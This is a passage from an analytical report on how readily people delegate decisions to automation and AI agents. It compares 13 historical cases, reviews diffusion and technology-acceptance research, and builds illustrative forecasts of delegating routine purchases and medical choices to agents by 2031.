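Trust had by far the strongest association with how much people wanted the AI to do. Moving from no trust to complete trust, four points on the scale, predicted a rise of about 1.9, compared with only 0.3 for a four-point rise in expected savings. People's general attitude to AI made no clear difference once the model included their views on the particular task. Neither did their ratings of how much the task affected their long-term well-being or that of people they cared about, although those questions come close to measuring the stakes.

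These associations do not establish causes. People rated their trust and their wish to delegate within the same few minutes, so someone who felt positive about an AI doing a task would probably have rated both highly. Wanting the AI to lead is also similar to wanting it to do more. Past use raises the same selection problem as driverless taxi rides, because people who chose to use AI may already have been more willing to delegate to it.

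The worry about losing fulfilment is less common in research on automation, which usually treats a task as a burden. A traveller who enjoys planning her trip loses that enjoyment when an agent does it for her, even if the agent does it perfectly. Improving the agent would not persuade her to use it, and might make her worry more.

### Why privacy concern made no difference

People in the survey worried most about privacy in mental health and personal finance, and least in learning. But after adjustment, a one-point rise in concern predicted almost no change in how much they wanted to delegate, with a plausible range of about 0.04 points either way.

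One explanation is that people worry about privacy but want the help anyway, much as iPhone owners kept using apps that tracked them. Wheeler and colleagues similarly conclude that privacy is one consideration among several.

The method could also hide an effect. Suppose that one point more concern about privacy lowers trust by 0.3 points, and that lower trust then makes people want less automation. Using the estimate for trust, the total effect of the concern would be

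−0.3 × 0.47 ≈ −0.14

But because the model holds trust constant, this drop would count as an effect of trust, and the estimated effect of privacy would still be zero. The model also compares ratings within each area of life, which removes any effect of people being more worried about mental health in general than about learning. The result therefore shows that privacy concern adds little once trust and the area of life are known, but a company that ignored privacy could still lose customers.

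Li and colleagues reached a different conclusion, finding lower acceptance for tasks involving sensitive data. This may be because they compared kinds of task and did not adjust for each person's trust in the AI.

### The limits of hypothetical choices

The people in Wheeler and colleagues' survey were not typical Americans. More than half used AI models like ChatGPT at least once a day, and 62% had a positive view of AI. In a 2025 Pew Research Center survey that the study cites, half of US adults were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life. The wider public might want to delegate less, or trust AI less for reasons that current users no longer consider.

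A larger problem is that respondents imagined an agent rather than using one, so none of them saved time or lost money because of its decisions. Experiments have the same weakness, since only seven of the 287 results that Li and colleagues collected came from real-world settings. Even sincere preferences may not guide behavior. Schaap and Bosse cite research in which people's preference for human or algorithmic advice did not predict how they used the advice.

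People who only imagine using a product also overlook the small burdens of using it. If asked whether she would let a pump set her insulin dose, a person with diabetes would probably think about the danger of a wrong dose, not about finger pricks and alarms.

Most of these studies also require the participant to pick the human or the algorithm, or to say how much she would hand over, so they cannot measure what happens when she does nothing. For instance, a survey asking employees how they wanted to save for retirement would probably not have predicted how many would keep the settings their employer chose when it enrolled them automatically.

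## Which factors predicted acceptance across the cases

Historical cases can't be rerun to test one feature at a time, as in an experiment, so this section compares cases that share some features and differ in others. The table below codes 13 cases for the nine candidate predictors. Y means a feature was present in a form that should favour delegation, P means it was partly present, N means it was absent, and a question mark means the evidence is inconclusive.

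| Case | Default on | Tedious or frequent | Low stakes | Reversible | Visible performance | Override | Recourse | Competition | No alternative | Switched on | Share of decisions, or scale | Kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Card autopay | N | Y | P | P | P | Y | Y | N | N | 20% of US accounts (2020) | 27% of active US accounts in one billing cycle (2024) | Few left (UK) |
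| Navigation | N | P | Y | Y | P | Y | N | N | N | About 25% of European drivers | Roughly 4% of trips | Slight decline in trials |
| Institutions' trading algorithms | N | Y | N | N | Y | Y | ? | Y | N | Over 60% of those surveyed (2004) | 37% of US volume (2023) | Use grew after failures |
| Ranked feeds | Y | Y | Y | P | N | P | N | N | P | 76% of active US users of X (2023) | ? | Over 90% in the first weeks (Twitter, 2016) |
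| Office elevators | Y | Y | N | N | Y | Y | ? | N | Y | ? | ? | Riders had little choice |
| MiniMed 670G pump | N | Y | N | N | Y | Y | ? | N | N | Studies cover only starters | 51% of the time in month six | 67% after a year |
| Control-IQ pump | N | Y | N | N | Y | Y | ? | N | N | Studies cover only starters | 86% of the time at six months | ? |
| Driverless taxis | N | P | N | N | P | P | ? | N | N | ? | Over 500,000 rides a week | ? |
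| Target-date funds | Y | P | N | P | N | Y | N | N | N | 84% of savers offered one | Whole account for 61% of savers | 99% made no trades in 2025 |
| Robo-advisers | N | P | N | P | N | Y | N | N | N | ? | About a tenth of the assets forecast | ? |
| Voice shopping | N | Y | Y | Y | N | Y | Y | N | N | 2% of device owners | ? | 10% of buyers tried again |
| Shopping agents | N | Y | Y | P | P | P | P | N | N | ? | 0.016% of Black Friday orders | ? |
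| Coding agents | N | Y | P | P | Y | Y | N | N | N | No approvals in 20% of new users' sessions | 80% of execution decisions | ? |

The number of favourable features does not predict acceptance. Voice shopping and office elevators tie for the most, with five each, but hardly anyone shopped by voice, while automatic elevators took over New York's office towers. Target-date funds have only two, and driverless taxis have none, yet weekly driverless taxi rides have grown about fiftyfold since 2023.

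Some pairs of rows are more informative. Target-date funds and robo-advisers differ in the table only in the default, although they also differ in fees and payroll deduction, which the table omits. The two insulin pumps have identical codes, yet patients kept the newer one in automatic mode far more of the time. Something outside the nine features must explain that gap, most likely upkeep, meaning the alarms, finger pricks and other work involved in using the pump. The features also omit price, which fell from about $1,000 to nothing for navigation.

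### Grading the predictors

The grades below are based on the table and on the experiments and before-and-after comparisons behind it. Upkeep and price are at the bottom because the idea that they matter came from these cases, so the same cases can't also test it.

| Predictor | Grade | Reason | Case that fits worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default | Well supported | Automatic enrolment raised participation in one pension plan from 37% to 86%, and all three stalled products lacked a default | Trading algorithms, which spread without one |
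| Tedium and frequency | Mixed | Present in most cases that spread, but also in voice shopping | Navigation, which drivers use most on trips they make once |
| Low stakes | Weak | People ride in and wear machines that could kill them | Control-IQ, which patients kept on despite the danger of a wrong dose |
| Reversibility | Weak | Institutions automated trades that they could not take back | Voice shopping, where buyers could return most goods |
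| Visible performance | Mixed | Institutions could measure trading costs, but in experiments the sight of errors drove people away | Target-date funds, whose results take decades to appear |
| Override | Mixed | A tiny power to adjust forecasts greatly raised use in experiments, but no case lacks an override entirely | Ranked feeds, which spread although the off switch was often awkward |
| Recourse | Weak | Americans had refund rights for over 35 years before card autopay took off | Voice shopping, which ordinary card protections covered |
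| Competition | Mixed | Strong in trading, but only there | Navigation, where each driver gains less as others follow the advice |
| No alternative | Mixed | Raises use whatever people think, but only elevators show it clearly | Target-date funds, which spread alongside other choices |
| Low upkeep | Mixed | The pump that interrupted less stayed on more, but it also dosed better | Robo-advisers, which need little attention and still disappointed forecasters |
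| Low price | Mixed | Free apps brought navigation to occasional users, and landlords saved operators' wages | Driverless taxis, whose riders paid more than Uber charged |

The weak grade for stakes means only that danger does not reliably stop people from using a machine that regulators have approved and others already ride in. Danger may still keep many people from trying one. Stakes also influence what institutions permit, as when California suspended the driverless permits of Waymo's rival Cruise.

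The grade for recourse mainly reflects a lack of evidence, and a good study could easily raise it. Five of the 13 rows have a question mark in the recourse column, and nobody has compared similar products with and without a right to a refund.

### Starting, widening and continuing

Defaults mostly affect whether people start, as does a well-timed question like the one on the autopay sign-up screens. People could have made the same choice without either, but most would not have got round to it.

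People who let software make some decisions don't necessarily let it make more later. Navigation users still chose most of their own routes, institutions' use of trading algorithms grew slowly, and fewer employees accepted each successive automatic rise in their pension contributions. Defaults can get people to delegate a lot at the start, as when savers' whole accounts go into one fund, but they seem less able to get people to delegate more later, at least when doing so reduces their take-home pay.

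Coding agents are the clearest case of people delegating more over time. Experienced users ran more sessions without approvals, though selection may explain part of that, and people who knew more about a task delegated more of it. Users could check the results by running tests, much as institutions could check an algorithm's trading costs. Visible performance may therefore matter more for widening delegation than for starting it, since new users haven't seen any results yet.

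People's reasons for continuing to use a system differ from their reasons for starting. Forgotten subscriptions continue because nobody cancels them. Elevator riders keep riding because the stairs are worse. Pump users need a machine they can tolerate at three in the morning. Research on AI hints at a similar difference. *Understanding AI adoption through expert discourse* reviews studies in which expected performance is the main driver of people's intention to adopt AI, but some find that it has no direct effect on their intention to keep using it.

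Public failures have ended the use of software less often than one might expect. Program trading continued after the 1987 crash, and Berlin's drivers kept asking for routes after malfunctions. But in the forecasting experiments, people readily abandoned a model that had made mistakes. Those participants could easily switch to their own judgment, which an institution that has rebuilt its trading desk around software can rarely do.

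### Who made the choice

In the cases with usable figures, adoption was much higher where a company or employer set the default than where people had to opt in. With a default in place, 76% used the ranked feed and 84% held a target-date fund. When people had to opt in, about a quarter used navigation regularly, a fifth had card autopay and 2% of device owners bought by voice. This comparison excludes the pump and coding figures because they cover people who had already chosen the product.

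Institutions' decisions may predict use only because employers and platforms install what they expect people to tolerate, but the timing supports a causal role. Trading in shares listed on the New York Stock Exchange became automated after the rules changed, and elevator operators left when landlords had a system that could handle crowds. An institution's decision is therefore a well-supported predictor of use, as a default is, but a poor predictor of what users would have chosen.

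Everett Rogers observed decades ago in *Diffusion of Innovations*, the standard work on how new ideas spread, that office workers may have little or no say when their organisation buys word-processing equipment. Legal Evolution (2017), in a guide to a later edition, sets out his three kinds of decision. In an optional decision each person chooses, in a collective decision the group must agree, and in an authority decision one person or body chooses for everyone. Authority decisions are generally the fastest and collective decisions the slowest.

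Rogers also warned that people may circumvent an authority decision while the organisation implements it. For example, a programmer whose employer requires her to approve each of an agent's requests could follow the rule but defeat its purpose by approving them all without reading them. This would not show up in adoption figures.

Institutions can also hold delegation back, as when retailers block shopping agents. The University of Pennsylvania's *Critiques* describes diffusion research's tendency to blame people for problems in the system around them, which it calls individual-blame bias. Blaming shoppers for the tiny share of Black Friday orders that agents placed would be an example.

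Even within one organisation, acceptance can vary with seniority. *Revisiting UTAUT for the Age of AI* (Wolfe, Price and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 2,257 professionals at a multinational consulting firm, of whom 1,256 used AI. Senior employees were more likely to use it, while years of experience and region made no difference. Senior employees may have more freedom to choose their tools, or their work may be better suited to AI.

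### Rogers's five attributes

Rogers's theory explains how quickly an innovation is adopted mainly by how potential users perceive five of its attributes. *Diffusion of Innovations and the Theory of Planned Behavior in Information Systems* (Weigel, Hazen and colleagues, 2014) pooled 58 articles on information technology to estimate how strongly each attribute correlates with adopting the technology or intending to. The last column shows the square of each correlation, which is the share of variation that the attribute would explain on its own.

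| Attribute | Meaning | Correlation | Explains alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relative advantage | Seems better than what it replaces | 0.42 | 18% |
| Compatibility | Fits people's values, experience and needs | 0.43 | 18% |
| Complexity | Seems hard to understand and use | −0.28 | 8% |
| Trialability | People can try it on a limited basis | 0.32 | 10% |
| Observability | Others can see the results | 0.38 | 14% |

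The percentages add up to almost 70%, but the attributes overlap, so adding them counts some of the same variation twice. The largest review of technology acceptance research, by Blut, Chong and colleagues (2022), in *Meta-Analysis of the Unified Theory of Acceptance and Use of Technology (UTAUT)*, found a correlation of 0.70 between compatibility and expected usefulness, which is close to relative advantage. With that overlap, relative advantage and compatibility together would explain

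(0.42² + 0.43² − 2 × 0.42 × 0.43 × 0.70) ÷ (1 − 0.70²) ≈ 0.21

or about 21%, hardly more than either does alone.

According to Legal Evolution, Rogers reported a much higher figure, with the five attributes explaining 49–87% of the variation in the rate of adoption. That figure is about how fast innovations spread through a group, while Weigel and colleagues' correlations are mostly about how willing particular people or organisations are to adopt one. An attribute could explain why one product outsells another and still predict poorly which customers will buy it.

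Relative advantage fits several cases well. Coding agents save hours of typing, while voice shopping saved only a few taps. Trialability fits less well, because a trial helps a product only if people like what they find. Voice shopping was very easy to try, since people already owned the speaker, but most buyers did not try it again. Observability is hard to apply to delegation, much of which happens in private. Neighbours can see solar panels on a roof, one of Rogers's examples, but not an automatic payment.

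Reviews disagree about these last two attributes. Kapoor, Dwivedi and Williams (2014), in *Rogers' Innovation Adoption Attributes*, examined 226 studies and found no significant effect of either. They averaged the studies' p-values, which measure how surprising a result would be if there were no effect. Weigel and colleagues' estimates are more reliable, because averaging p-values doesn't account for the size of each study and only a small fraction of the studies reported the necessary statistics.

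The review is more useful as an account of how the research was done. Of the studies that covered relative advantage, 78% measured people's perceptions after they had decided whether to adopt. Someone who has used a product for a year will probably describe it as useful and compatible with her life, partly because she has arranged her life around it. More than 85% of the studies examined a single innovation, so they could not compare a success with a failure. Over 90% measured only adoption, not what people did with the innovation afterwards.

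Rogers described the same oversight in his own early work. In 1954 he asked an Iowa farmer whether he used a new weed spray. The farmer explained at length the unusual ways he used it, but Rogers just recorded him as an "adopter". By that method, a driver who follows her navigation app on every trip and one who uses it twice a year would both count as adopters.

### Technology acceptance models

A second family of theories concerns people's beliefs about a technology. The original technology acceptance model attributes use to the beliefs that a system is useful and that it is easy to use. The Unified Theory of Acceptance and Use of Technology (UTAUT) combined that model with seven others in 2003. It added social influence, meaning whether people who matter to the user think she should use the system, and facilitating conditions, such as training and technical support. A later version for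 consumers added enjoyment, value for money and habit.

Blut and colleagues tested the consumer version on 1,935 samples with about 737,000 users. It explained 63% of the variation in people's intention to use a technology but only 36% of the variation in actual use. Adding compatibility, education, cost and personal innovativeness (a taste for trying new technology) raised these figures to 74% and 47%.

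The most important result for predicting delegation is that intention to use only partly predicted actual use. The correlation was 0.50, so intention alone explained a quarter of the variation in use. The correlation also varied widely between settings, with most true values likely between 0.17 and 0.83.

Habit had the strongest correlation with use, at 0.56, followed by intention, usefulness at 0.46 and compatibility at 0.44. The correlation was 0.36 for ease of use and −0.26 for cost. Habit helps explain continued use but can't explain initial use, because it forms only after people have started. Measures of habit may also partly measure use itself. For example, a model that predicts next month's autopay payments from the habit of paying automatically will be accurate but won't explain much about why people use autopay.

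Social influence had a correlation of 0.43 with intention, but its effect was only about −0.05 after controlling for the other factors. The research that Wolfe and colleagues review suggests that it matters mainly in the early stages of adoption or where an organisation requires use, and fades as people form their own opinions. If so, social pressure would matter more in an employee's first month with an AI agent than in her second year.

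*A Meta-Analysis of the Role of Environment-Based Voluntariness in Information Technology Acceptance* (Wu and Lederer, 2009) found that whether use was voluntary made no difference to the effects of usefulness and ease of use on actual usage. People's opinion of a system should have less effect on whether they use it if they have to, and Wu and Lederer had expected something similar. They suggest that the sample may have been too small or that the original studies measured usage badly, so the result is weak evidence against the idea.

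Acceptance models can explain much of the variation in people's intention to adopt robo-advisers and still be little help in forecasting how much people will use them. In *Assessing the utility of advanced adoption models for AI-based financial services*, three such models explained between 58% and 73% of that variation. Yet the industry's American assets came to about a tenth of a forecast based on people's stated willingness. The models explain why some people are keener than others, and they would do so equally well if everyone were much less keen.

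For the same reason, the models don't account for the effect of a default. Participation jumped at the company that began enrolling employees in its pension plan automatically, but the employees' beliefs about the plan need not have changed. A questionnaire about those beliefs might have explained the differences between employees very well, both before and after the change, without explaining the jump.

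The models also don't measure scope, or how much a person will let the software do. They were designed for tools such as word processors, which act only when instructed. Li and colleagues treated AI as both a tool and an agent, and found that its role affects acceptance. A person who considers an AI agent useful and easy to use could reasonably let it compare flights but not buy a ticket.

### Limits of the comparison

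Nine features, each either present or absent, can combine in 2⁹ = 512 ways. The 13 cases cover at most 12 of those combinations, since the two pumps share one. Thirteen cases are too few for any statistical method to separate the effects of nine predictors, so the grades depend more on experiments and on comparisons within a single case than on the rows of the table.

Some features also tend to occur together. Tasks that people do often usually have low stakes, and low-stakes mistakes are usually easy to correct. When an institution makes the choice, it often sets the default, covers the cost and removes the alternative. The growth of target-date funds is therefore evidence of the combined effect of everything employers set up, and only the enrolment studies isolate the effect of the default.

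The outcome data are uneven too. Only four rows record what users chose to do on all three measures, and even those mix countries and years. "Share of decisions" refers to trips in one row and trading volume in another, so ranking the cases by that column would be misleading.

Hindsight may have influenced the codes. Voice shopping has a Y for tedium because people keep reordering batteries and washing powder. But shoppers can already do this on their phones in a few taps, so someone who knew that voice shopping had failed might code tedium as absent. Tedium would then look like a better predictor. Coding products launched this year, before anyone knows which ones will spread, would avoid this bias.

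Most of the figures come from the United States, where employers run many retirement plans and customers could ignore card autopay for a long time. Card autopay caught on earlier in Britain with much the same technology, so a predictor that looks weak in American data could be stronger in a country with different banks, laws or habits.

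## Forecasting what people will hand to AI agents

A forecaster can base a starting estimate for AI agents on the 13 cases, then adjust it for how agents differ from those cases. Earlier predictions about delegation give some idea of how far off the forecast could be.

### Cheques, driverless cars and human control

In the 1960s American bankers came to expect a "checkless society", in which computers would move money without paper. *How the Future Shaped the Past* (Bátiz-Lazo, Haigh and Stearns, 2013) describes how IBM's chief executive promoted the idea to bankers in 1965. Soon afterwards Dale Reistad, the American Bankers Association's director of automation, called it "nearly inevitable" that banks would develop a system without cheques by 1980.

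*What Ever Happened to the "Checkless Society"?* (Baker, 1974) pointed out that the move away from cheques was already coming much more slowly than predicted. The Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago's *Electronic Funds Transfer* (1980) called the predictions premature and reported that Americans were writing more cheques than ever. It added that the promise finally seemed to be coming true, but the number of cheques banks paid rose from about 33 billion in 1979 to almost 50 billion in 1995 before it fell. By 2024 it was 9.2 billion, or 4% of non-cash payments, down from 59% in 2000, according to the Federal Reserve's *National Payment Volumes, Top-Line Data (CY 2015-24)*.

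Reistad predicted the direction of change correctly but got the date wrong by several decades. One reason may be that the case for change rested on the banks' cost of handling cheques, an estimated $3.5 billion a year in 1967, while customers with chequebooks had no such problem. Many of the people making the prediction also sold computers or advice. Bátiz-Lazo and colleagues argue that once most bankers believed the prediction, a bank that did nothing risked looking backward.

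The forecasters could also be wrong about how a change would happen. In 1966 the computing expert Robert Head dismissed bank credit cards as "ill-advised retrogressions" from the checkless future. Credit cards accounted for 28% of American noncash payments in 2024.

In 1995 the largest American cheque printers made a duller forecast that proved more accurate. They predicted that online banking would take off and that cheque numbers would decline in the next century, according to a prediction archived by Elon University. They gave no precise date, which made the forecast easier to get right, but they were closing plants because of it.

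Predictions about driverless cars failed because the cars were not ready. In 2016 John Zimmer, a co-founder of the ride-hailing company Lyft, said driverless cars would provide most of its rides within five years. In 2019 Elon Musk predicted that Tesla would have more than a million robotaxis the following year. In 2021 people still drove nearly all of Lyft's customers, and Tesla had no robotaxis in service. These failed predictions are evidence about engineering and regulation, but they provide little evidence about whether passengers would accept driverless cars.

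Disappointment can then make forecasters too cautious. In 2022 the computer scientist Raymond Perrault doubted that self-driving cars would operate at scale outside controlled conditions without much more reliable AI. Four years later Waymo was giving half a million rides a week on city streets, though it is arguable whether that meets Perrault's condition.

Perrault was answering a canvass of technology experts by Elon University and the Pew Research Center in summer 2022, a few months before ChatGPT appeared. The question was whether, by 2035, designers would let people easily control most technology-aided decisions relevant to their lives. Elon University's *Anonymous Responses* (2023) reports that 56% said no and 44% said yes. The respondents were not a random sample of experts, and the page describes the 44% as people who "hope or expect" that outcome, so some of them may have hoped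 for it without expecting it.

The question also concerned design, and people may not use good controls even when they have them. One respondent, a policy professional at an AI organisation, expected people to have control in 2035 but to stop valuing it because the software's recommendations would usually be very good. That respondent could answer yes and still expect people to delegate a great deal.

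### From intention to behaviour

Surveys of what people intend to do are an alternative to expert opinion. *The Intention–Behavior Gap* (Sheeran and Webb, 2016) reports an average correlation of 0.53 between intentions and later behaviour across 422 studies, close to Blut and colleagues' figure for technology.

That correlation overstates how much changing people's intentions changes their behaviour. In experiments that changed intentions by a medium-to-large amount, behaviour changed by only a small-to-medium amount. Most of the gap comes from people who intend to act but don't. The vaccination study *Factors Affecting Intention to Receive and Self-Reported Receipt of 2009 Pandemic (H1N1)* cites an estimate that about 47% of people who intend to act don't. Stable intentions predict behaviour best.

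People's stated plans are a weaker guide to what they will buy when the product is new. Alexander (2008), in *Learning, Thinking, Buying, Using*, scored 28 communication and entertainment technologies by how new they seemed to consumers. People were less likely to plan to buy the really new ones within six months, and those who did plan to were less likely to follow through. The difference in follow-through was small soon after the survey and grew with time. Letting software spend money unsupervised is new to most people, so their answers about it should probably be discounted more than answers about replacing a car.

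Purchase intentions predict car sales well. *Sales Forecasts for Existing Consumer Products and Services* (Armstrong, Morwitz and Kumar, 2000) tested forecasts of French and American car sales and American wireless subscriptions. Forecasts based on intentions beat a simple extrapolation of past sales in all four data sets, and averaging several of these forecasts cut the error by about a third. An earlier study of cars and houses had found that extrapolation did better.

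The researchers list conditions under which people's intentions should be useful for predicting what they will do. Among other things, people need a definite plan, they must be able to carry it out, and new information must be unlikely to change it. Intentions to use AI agents meet these conditions poorly. A shopper can't carry out her plan if the shop blocks her agent, and she may change her mind after seeing a product released next month.

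A survey can predict the number of users accurately but be wrong about who they will be. Suppose 100 of 1,000 people say they will let an agent buy for them, and 53 do. Of the 900 who say they won't, 5% do so anyway, perhaps because a friend recommends it. That makes 53 + 45 = 98 users, close to the 100 the survey suggested, but nearly half of them had said no. If a shop instead switches the feature on for all 1,000 people and a fifth switch it off, there are 800 users, eight times as many as the survey suggested.

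Forecasters can correct for some of this by using the share of people who said they would buy in earlier periods and then did or, for a new product, the same share for a similar product. *The role of stated intentions in new product purchase forecasting* (Hsiao, Sun and Morwitz, 2002) also recommends asking for a probability instead of a yes or no. Someone with no plan to use an agent may still put the chance at 20%, which a yes-or-no question would miss. But no one yet has a record of how many people who say they would delegate purchases to an agent later do so.

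### The Bass diffusion model

When a product has begun to spread, forecasters often fit a curve to its sales. The best-known one comes from a model that Frank Bass published in 1969. Lilien, Rangaswamy and De Bruyn (2017) set out its central assumption, which in terms of shares is

chance that a remaining non-adopter adopts now = p + q × F(t)

F(t) is the share of eventual adopters who have adopted by time t. The coefficient of innovation, p, represents influences from outside the group, such as advertising. The coefficient of imitation, q, represents the influence of people who have already adopted. With p = 0.03 and q = 0.38, the chance is about 3% a year at launch and 0.03 + 0.38 × 0.5 = 22% a year once half the eventual adopters have joined. Solving for F(t) gives an S-shaped curve:

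F(t) = (1 − e^−(p+q)t) / (1 + (q/p)e^−(p+q)t)

After five years, e^−0.41×5 is about 0.129, so

F(5) = (1 − 0.129) / (1 + 12.67 × 0.129) ≈ 0.33

and about a third of eventual adopters have adopted.

The answer depends heavily on p. *Product Adoption and Diffusion* gives a range of 0.0007 to 0.03 for the average p found in research, and 0.38 to 0.5 for the average q. The table keeps q at 0.38.

| Years after launch | Adopted if p = 0.03 | Adopted if p = 0.0007 |
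|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4% | 0.1% |
| 5 | 33% | 1% |
| 10 | 81% | 7% |
| 15 | 97% | 36% |

Both columns use averages from published research, yet they differ by a factor of more than 30 after five years. *A Meta-analysis of Applications of Diffusion Models* (Sultan, Farley and Lehmann, 1990) pooled 213 applications of such models and showed how to combine past estimates with new data as they arrive, which helps a forecaster narrow down the speed of adoption. But these forecasts are generally not very accurate until new adoptions have peaked, which takes about six years with the first column's values.

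All these percentages are shares of the people who will eventually adopt. The forecaster has to estimate how many people that is, because the model starts from a fixed group, "all of whom will eventually adopt the product", as Lilien and colleagues put it. If 5% of adults will ever let an agent buy groceries, the first column implies that 1.7% do so after five years. If 60% will, it implies 20%, and the curve has the same shape. In the extended version described in *The Bass Model*, price cuts and advertising make people adopt sooner, but the forecaster still has to estimate the number of eventual adopters.

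The model also doesn't measure how much people delegate, because it counts each person once, when she starts. A shopper who lets an agent reorder cat food counts the same as one who lets it run her household budget. The model doesn't account for people who stop, yet a third of one group of insulin pump users gave up automatic mode within a year. It also can't represent an employer enrolling the whole staff at once.

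Early figures for AI agents are a particularly poor basis for such a curve. The 197-fold rise in orders placed by agents in a year probably came more from new products and newly opened shops than from shoppers copying one another.

### Two illustrative forecasts

The two forecasts below illustrate a method. Their inputs are rough and the adjustments are judgments, so another forecaster could reasonably get different numbers.

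The first question is what share of American online shoppers will, in a typical month at the end of 2031, let an AI agent buy a routine item without their approving the purchase. It assumes that the large retailers allow agents and that customers have to turn the feature on.

Card autopay and voice shopping make a reasonable reference class, because both involved frequent payments and neither was on by default. Autopay reached 27% of active card accounts, after decades. Only 2% of device owners had bought by voice. With two figures so far apart, the geometric mean is a better midpoint than the ordinary average, which the larger figure would dominate:

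√(2% × 27%) ≈ 7%

The second forecast is the share of American adults facing a choice between medical treatments in 2031 who will let an AI make it, without weighing the options themselves or getting a clinician's recommendation. A reference class is much harder to find for this forecast. Insulin pumps are a poor match because a pump revises its dose every few minutes, while an operation happens once. The nearest figure is a stated preference from Wheeler and colleagues' survey, in which people wanted AI to do the entire task in 10% of ratings about physical health. Halving that to account for people who don't follow through gives 5%, which is probably still too high because the respondents were keen AI users rating everyday tasks.

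The adjustments multiply the odds, which are the share divided by one minus the share. This keeps a large adjustment from pushing the resulting share above 100%.

| | Routine purchases | Medical treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Starting rate | 7% | 5% |
| Default | × 1.5 | × 0.5 |
| Recourse | × 0.8 | × 0.7 |
| Reversibility | × 1 | × 0.7 |
| Result | About 8% | About 1% |
| Plausible range | 2–25% | 0.2–5% |

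For purchases, the feature is off by default, as it was in both reference cases. But sellers have a strong incentive to offer it at checkout, and a well-timed offer accounted for half of autopay enrolment at one company. This raises the odds by half. Recourse lowers them a little, because a customer who authorised an agent may struggle to argue that its purchase was unauthorised. Reversibility doesn't change the odds, because customers can return most household goods, as they could with voice shopping. The combined adjustment gives odds of 0.075 × 1.2 = 0.09, or a probability of about 8%.

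The forecast for adoption ranges roughly from as low as voice shopping to as high as autopay. If retailers switched the feature on for everyone, ranked feeds and target-date funds would be better comparisons, and most customers might end up delegating. Even 2% could be too high if the largest retailers blocked agents.

If 8% of shoppers let agents buy things unsupervised, agents would still make far less than 8% of all purchases that way. If those shoppers delegated a tenth of their purchases and bought as much as everyone else, the share would be 0.08 × 0.10 = 0.8%.

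In the medical case, the patient gets a clinician's recommendation by default, which works against the software. She also knows whom to hold responsible if a hospital errs, and surgery is usually permanent. Together, these factors lower the odds from 0.053 to 0.013, a probability of about 1%. For a drug that she could stop taking, the reversibility adjustment doesn't apply, and the forecast is just under 2%. Recourse and reversibility had weak support across the historical cases, so their multipliers stay fairly close to 1. Dropping both would still leave the forecast below 3%, and the choice of starting rate affects it more.

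The 1% figure excludes people who take an AI's advice and then make the decision with a doctor. The British trial of chatbot advice suggests there could be very many of them.

Patients could also lose much of their choice of treatment without deciding to delegate it. The policy professional in Elon University's canvass imagined software generating the treatment options and an insurer refusing to pay if the patient chose anything else. A forecast of patients' willingness to delegate would miss this, because the insurer would be the one delegating.

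### Whether AI agents break the pattern

Both forecasts assume that AI agents resemble the older cases, and there are good reasons to think they don't.

Earlier products such as autopay and robo-advisers each needed their own sign-up, and each company had to earn its own customers, so liking one product did not automatically lead a customer to use another. One AI agent can handle shopping, travel and email, so a person who has connected her card and calendar for one task has already done most of the work of delegating the next. Biswas and colleagues also found that confidence gained on one task carries over in part to another.

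An agent can also try to persuade people to use it. An autopay sign-up screen shows everyone the same few words, but a chatbot can ask a hesitant customer what worries her and answer it, or suggest a trial with a €20 limit. Agents also keep improving, so someone who gave up on a shopping agent last year might find that it now works, whereas voice shopping was much the same in 2019 as in 2018.

However, many of an agent's errors are hard to see. A driver knows when they arrive late, but a patient never learns how the other treatment would have gone. Participants in the forecasting experiments were less willing to use a model after seeing its errors, so when errors are hidden, people may keep using agents they should stop using. This weakens the link between how good an agent is and how much people rely on it, and so undermines any forecast that assumes people will trust better agents more.

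Liability is a more direct obstacle. An internet pioneer in the Elon University canvass argued that driverless cars had spread slowly because whoever makes a decision becomes liable for it, and that other uses of machine learning would spread slowly for the same reason. The pioneer said developers were not paid enough to accept that liability and could not insure against it. Liability would restrain companies before it restrained their customers, as with United's limits on booking agents.

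Believers in the checkless society also thought that computers had made the past irrelevant. In Bátiz-Lazo and colleagues' account, such visions attract people because they promise a radical break. That is a reason to be suspicious of the same argument about AI agents, but it doesn't refute the argument, since checks eventually almost disappeared from everyday payments. On balance, the differences between AI agents and the earlier cases justify widening the forecast ranges more than raising the central estimate. Breadth is the difference most likely to make the forecasts above too low, because none of the 13 cases had anything like it.

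### Published forecasts and early signs

Most published forecasts of agent adoption come from companies that advise or finance businesses, as did most forecasts of robo-advisers' growth. Gartner predicted in 2024 that AI agents would make at least 15% of day-to-day work decisions by 2028, up from none in 2024. Morgan Stanley estimated in 2025 that AI shopping agents could account for 10–20% of American online spending by 2030.

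These figures are much higher than the 0.8% of purchases in the illustration above, but they count different things. A sale can involve an agent even if the shopper approves it, and shoppers will probably approve most such sales. To reach 10% by 2030, the share would have to grow about 60% a year from EMARKETER's 1.5% for AI platforms in 2026, which is fast but possible. Starting from agents' 0.016% share of Black Friday orders, it would have to grow roughly 600-fold. Gartner's forecast is even harder to check, because there is no agreed way to count a day's work decisions.

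In the Pew Research Center's *The Future of Human Agency*, Perrault allowed for significant delegation of simple investments and better support for choices about education and jobs. Perrault could not see AI ever choosing someone's house, or life-and-death health decisions ever becoming completely automated. This order fits the two illustrations, but the record doesn't support "ever", since Joshua Shirley of Otis was just as sure about elevator operators in 1950.

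Several measurable signs would show within a year or two which forecasts are too low or too high.

| Sign to measure | What it would suggest |
|---|---|
| Share of agent orders that no person approved | Above about a tenth, shoppers are moving past advice and approval |
| Whether a large retailer turns standing permission on by default | Use could jump whatever surveys say |
| Share of users who keep standing permission after a wrong purchase | High retention would make autopay a better guide than voice shopping |
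| Whether insurers sell cover for agents' mistakes, and at what price | Cheap cover would remove a reason for companies to hold agents back |
| Share of patients who choose a treatment against a clinician's recommendation after consulting an AI | A steady rise would make 1% look too low |

The first of these is the most useful and should be among the easiest to collect, because AP2 already distinguishes single approvals from standing permissions. Companies that count orders placed by agents, such as Forter, would only have to report the two kinds separately.
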